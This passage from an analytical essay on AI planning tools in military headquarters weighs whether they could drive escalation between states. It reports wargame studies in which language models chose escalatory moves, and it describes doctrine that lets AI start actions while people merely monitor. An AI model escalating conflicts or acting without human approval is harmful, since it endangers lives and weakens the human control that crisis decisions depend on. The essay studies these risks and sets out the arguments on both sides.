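Researchers don't agree on what causes the escalation. Rivera and colleagues suggest that models learn it from academic writing, which analyses how conflicts grow more than how they end, but they didn't test this. A game's rules or a prompt's wording may also contribute. League and Dawson (2026) ran their own game with AI players as two nuclear-armed neighbours, and argue in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that the source is still unknown.

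### What these games can't show about a staff

In most of these studies, the model's choice became the leader's decision. In a headquarters, the model might draft five options, an officer might discard two, and the commander might choose one of the others or none. A model might often propose nuclear threats that officers always reject. Those proposals would have no effect on a crisis unless seeing them made a conventional missile strike look moderate, in which case the effect could be large. A game without officers can't show which would happen.

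The games are more useful for finding weaknesses to check before a headquarters relies on a model. If a deadline changes a model's behaviour in a game, a buyer can give the tool it plans to use the same problem with and without the deadline, then compare the options the tool proposes. The buyer should run this test with the instructions and data the tool will use in practice, because these may affect the result as much as the choice of model.

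Games with human players are more relevant to this question. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) calls for experimental wargames to study how decision-support AI might change nuclear crises. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* draws on randomised crisis games held with experienced players in early 2023. It concludes that human decisions remain central to crisis management, but that gaps in intelligence about a rival's algorithms can make escalation more likely in some circumstances. Those games predate today's planning agents, so they provide little evidence about staffs that work with such agents.

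### Why a rapid spiral may not happen

Sceptics can point out that a plan has to pass through people, networks and supply units before an enemy can see its effects, so faster planning alone may not get aircraft deployed any sooner. Governments also usually keep the decision to attack another state for themselves, and they can wait even when a plan is ready.

Better information could also stop a crisis early. In the Taiwan example, software that compared the Chinese ships' fuel and supplies with those of past exercises might show that the ships could stay at sea for only four days. Staff would then discount the first warning before anyone moved a tanker. Harvard's Belfer Center describes automated warnings that could pause an engagement when they detect risk factors. Lamparth and colleagues criticize the models but think low-cost simulations could help states find ways to avoid unintended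 escalation.

Leaders may also become more careful because they know that AI can fail. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* raises this possibility and describes the evidence on how armed forces will use AI in their nuclear systems as "nascent". That is a reason to doubt confident predictions of either safety or disaster.

Faster staff work can give leaders more time to think. Suppose a government has six hours to answer a Chinese move and its staff needs four of them to prepare options, leaving two for discussion. If software cuts the preparation to one hour, the leaders have five. But if the Chinese headquarters also speeds up and makes its next move after two hours, the leaders have only one. The benefit therefore depends on whether the other side uses the time it saves to deliberate or to move sooner.

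### Are the brakes being removed?

The main reply to the sceptics is that armed forces are deliberately weakening some of these brakes. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy lets officials waive approval and testing requirements, and its revised targeting doctrine foresees AI that starts actions while people monitor it. An article from the Irregular Warfare Center contrasts such trends with the actions of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged a warning of an American missile to be a false alarm. Sunlight on clouds had triggered the satellite warning. The article claims that every structural trend in military AI now works against pausing as he did.

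According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But these promises cover only that last step, and moves such as tanker flights and missile dispersals come much earlier. By the time a president has to decide whether to use nuclear weapons, those moves may have left few good choices.

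Approval by officers also does less to prevent escalation than it sounds, partly because they may approve too readily, but also because careful review can miss the problem. In the Taiwan example, both officers could check their recommendation thoroughly and still approve it, because moving a tanker and hiding a launcher are each sensible precautions. The mistake is in the sequence of actions, which neither officer is responsible for reviewing. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, argues that policymakers have neglected this kind of software because they wrongly assume that it preserves human control.

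Logistical and political constraints are harder to remove. A waiver cannot speed up a convoy crossing the Pacific, for example. A fast spiral is therefore most likely in actions that need few supplies and that governments might delegate, such as jamming, cyber operations, changes in alert level and movements of nearby forces. Missiles already within range also need little preparation, but leaders are less likely to delegate the decision to fire them at another state.

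### Has it happened?

No documented use of headquarters AI, from Transcom's airfield tools to Maven in Iran, shows software causing an unintended escalation between states. The Minab strike happened in a war that the US government had already decided to start, and no public account suggests that US and Iranian software were reacting to each other.

Such a case would also be hard to recognise. In the Taiwan example, the US logs would contain a warning, a precaution and then a stronger warning, but a staff that had correctly detected a blockade could have produced the same logs. Only the Chinese logs would record that the launchers moved because of the tankers.
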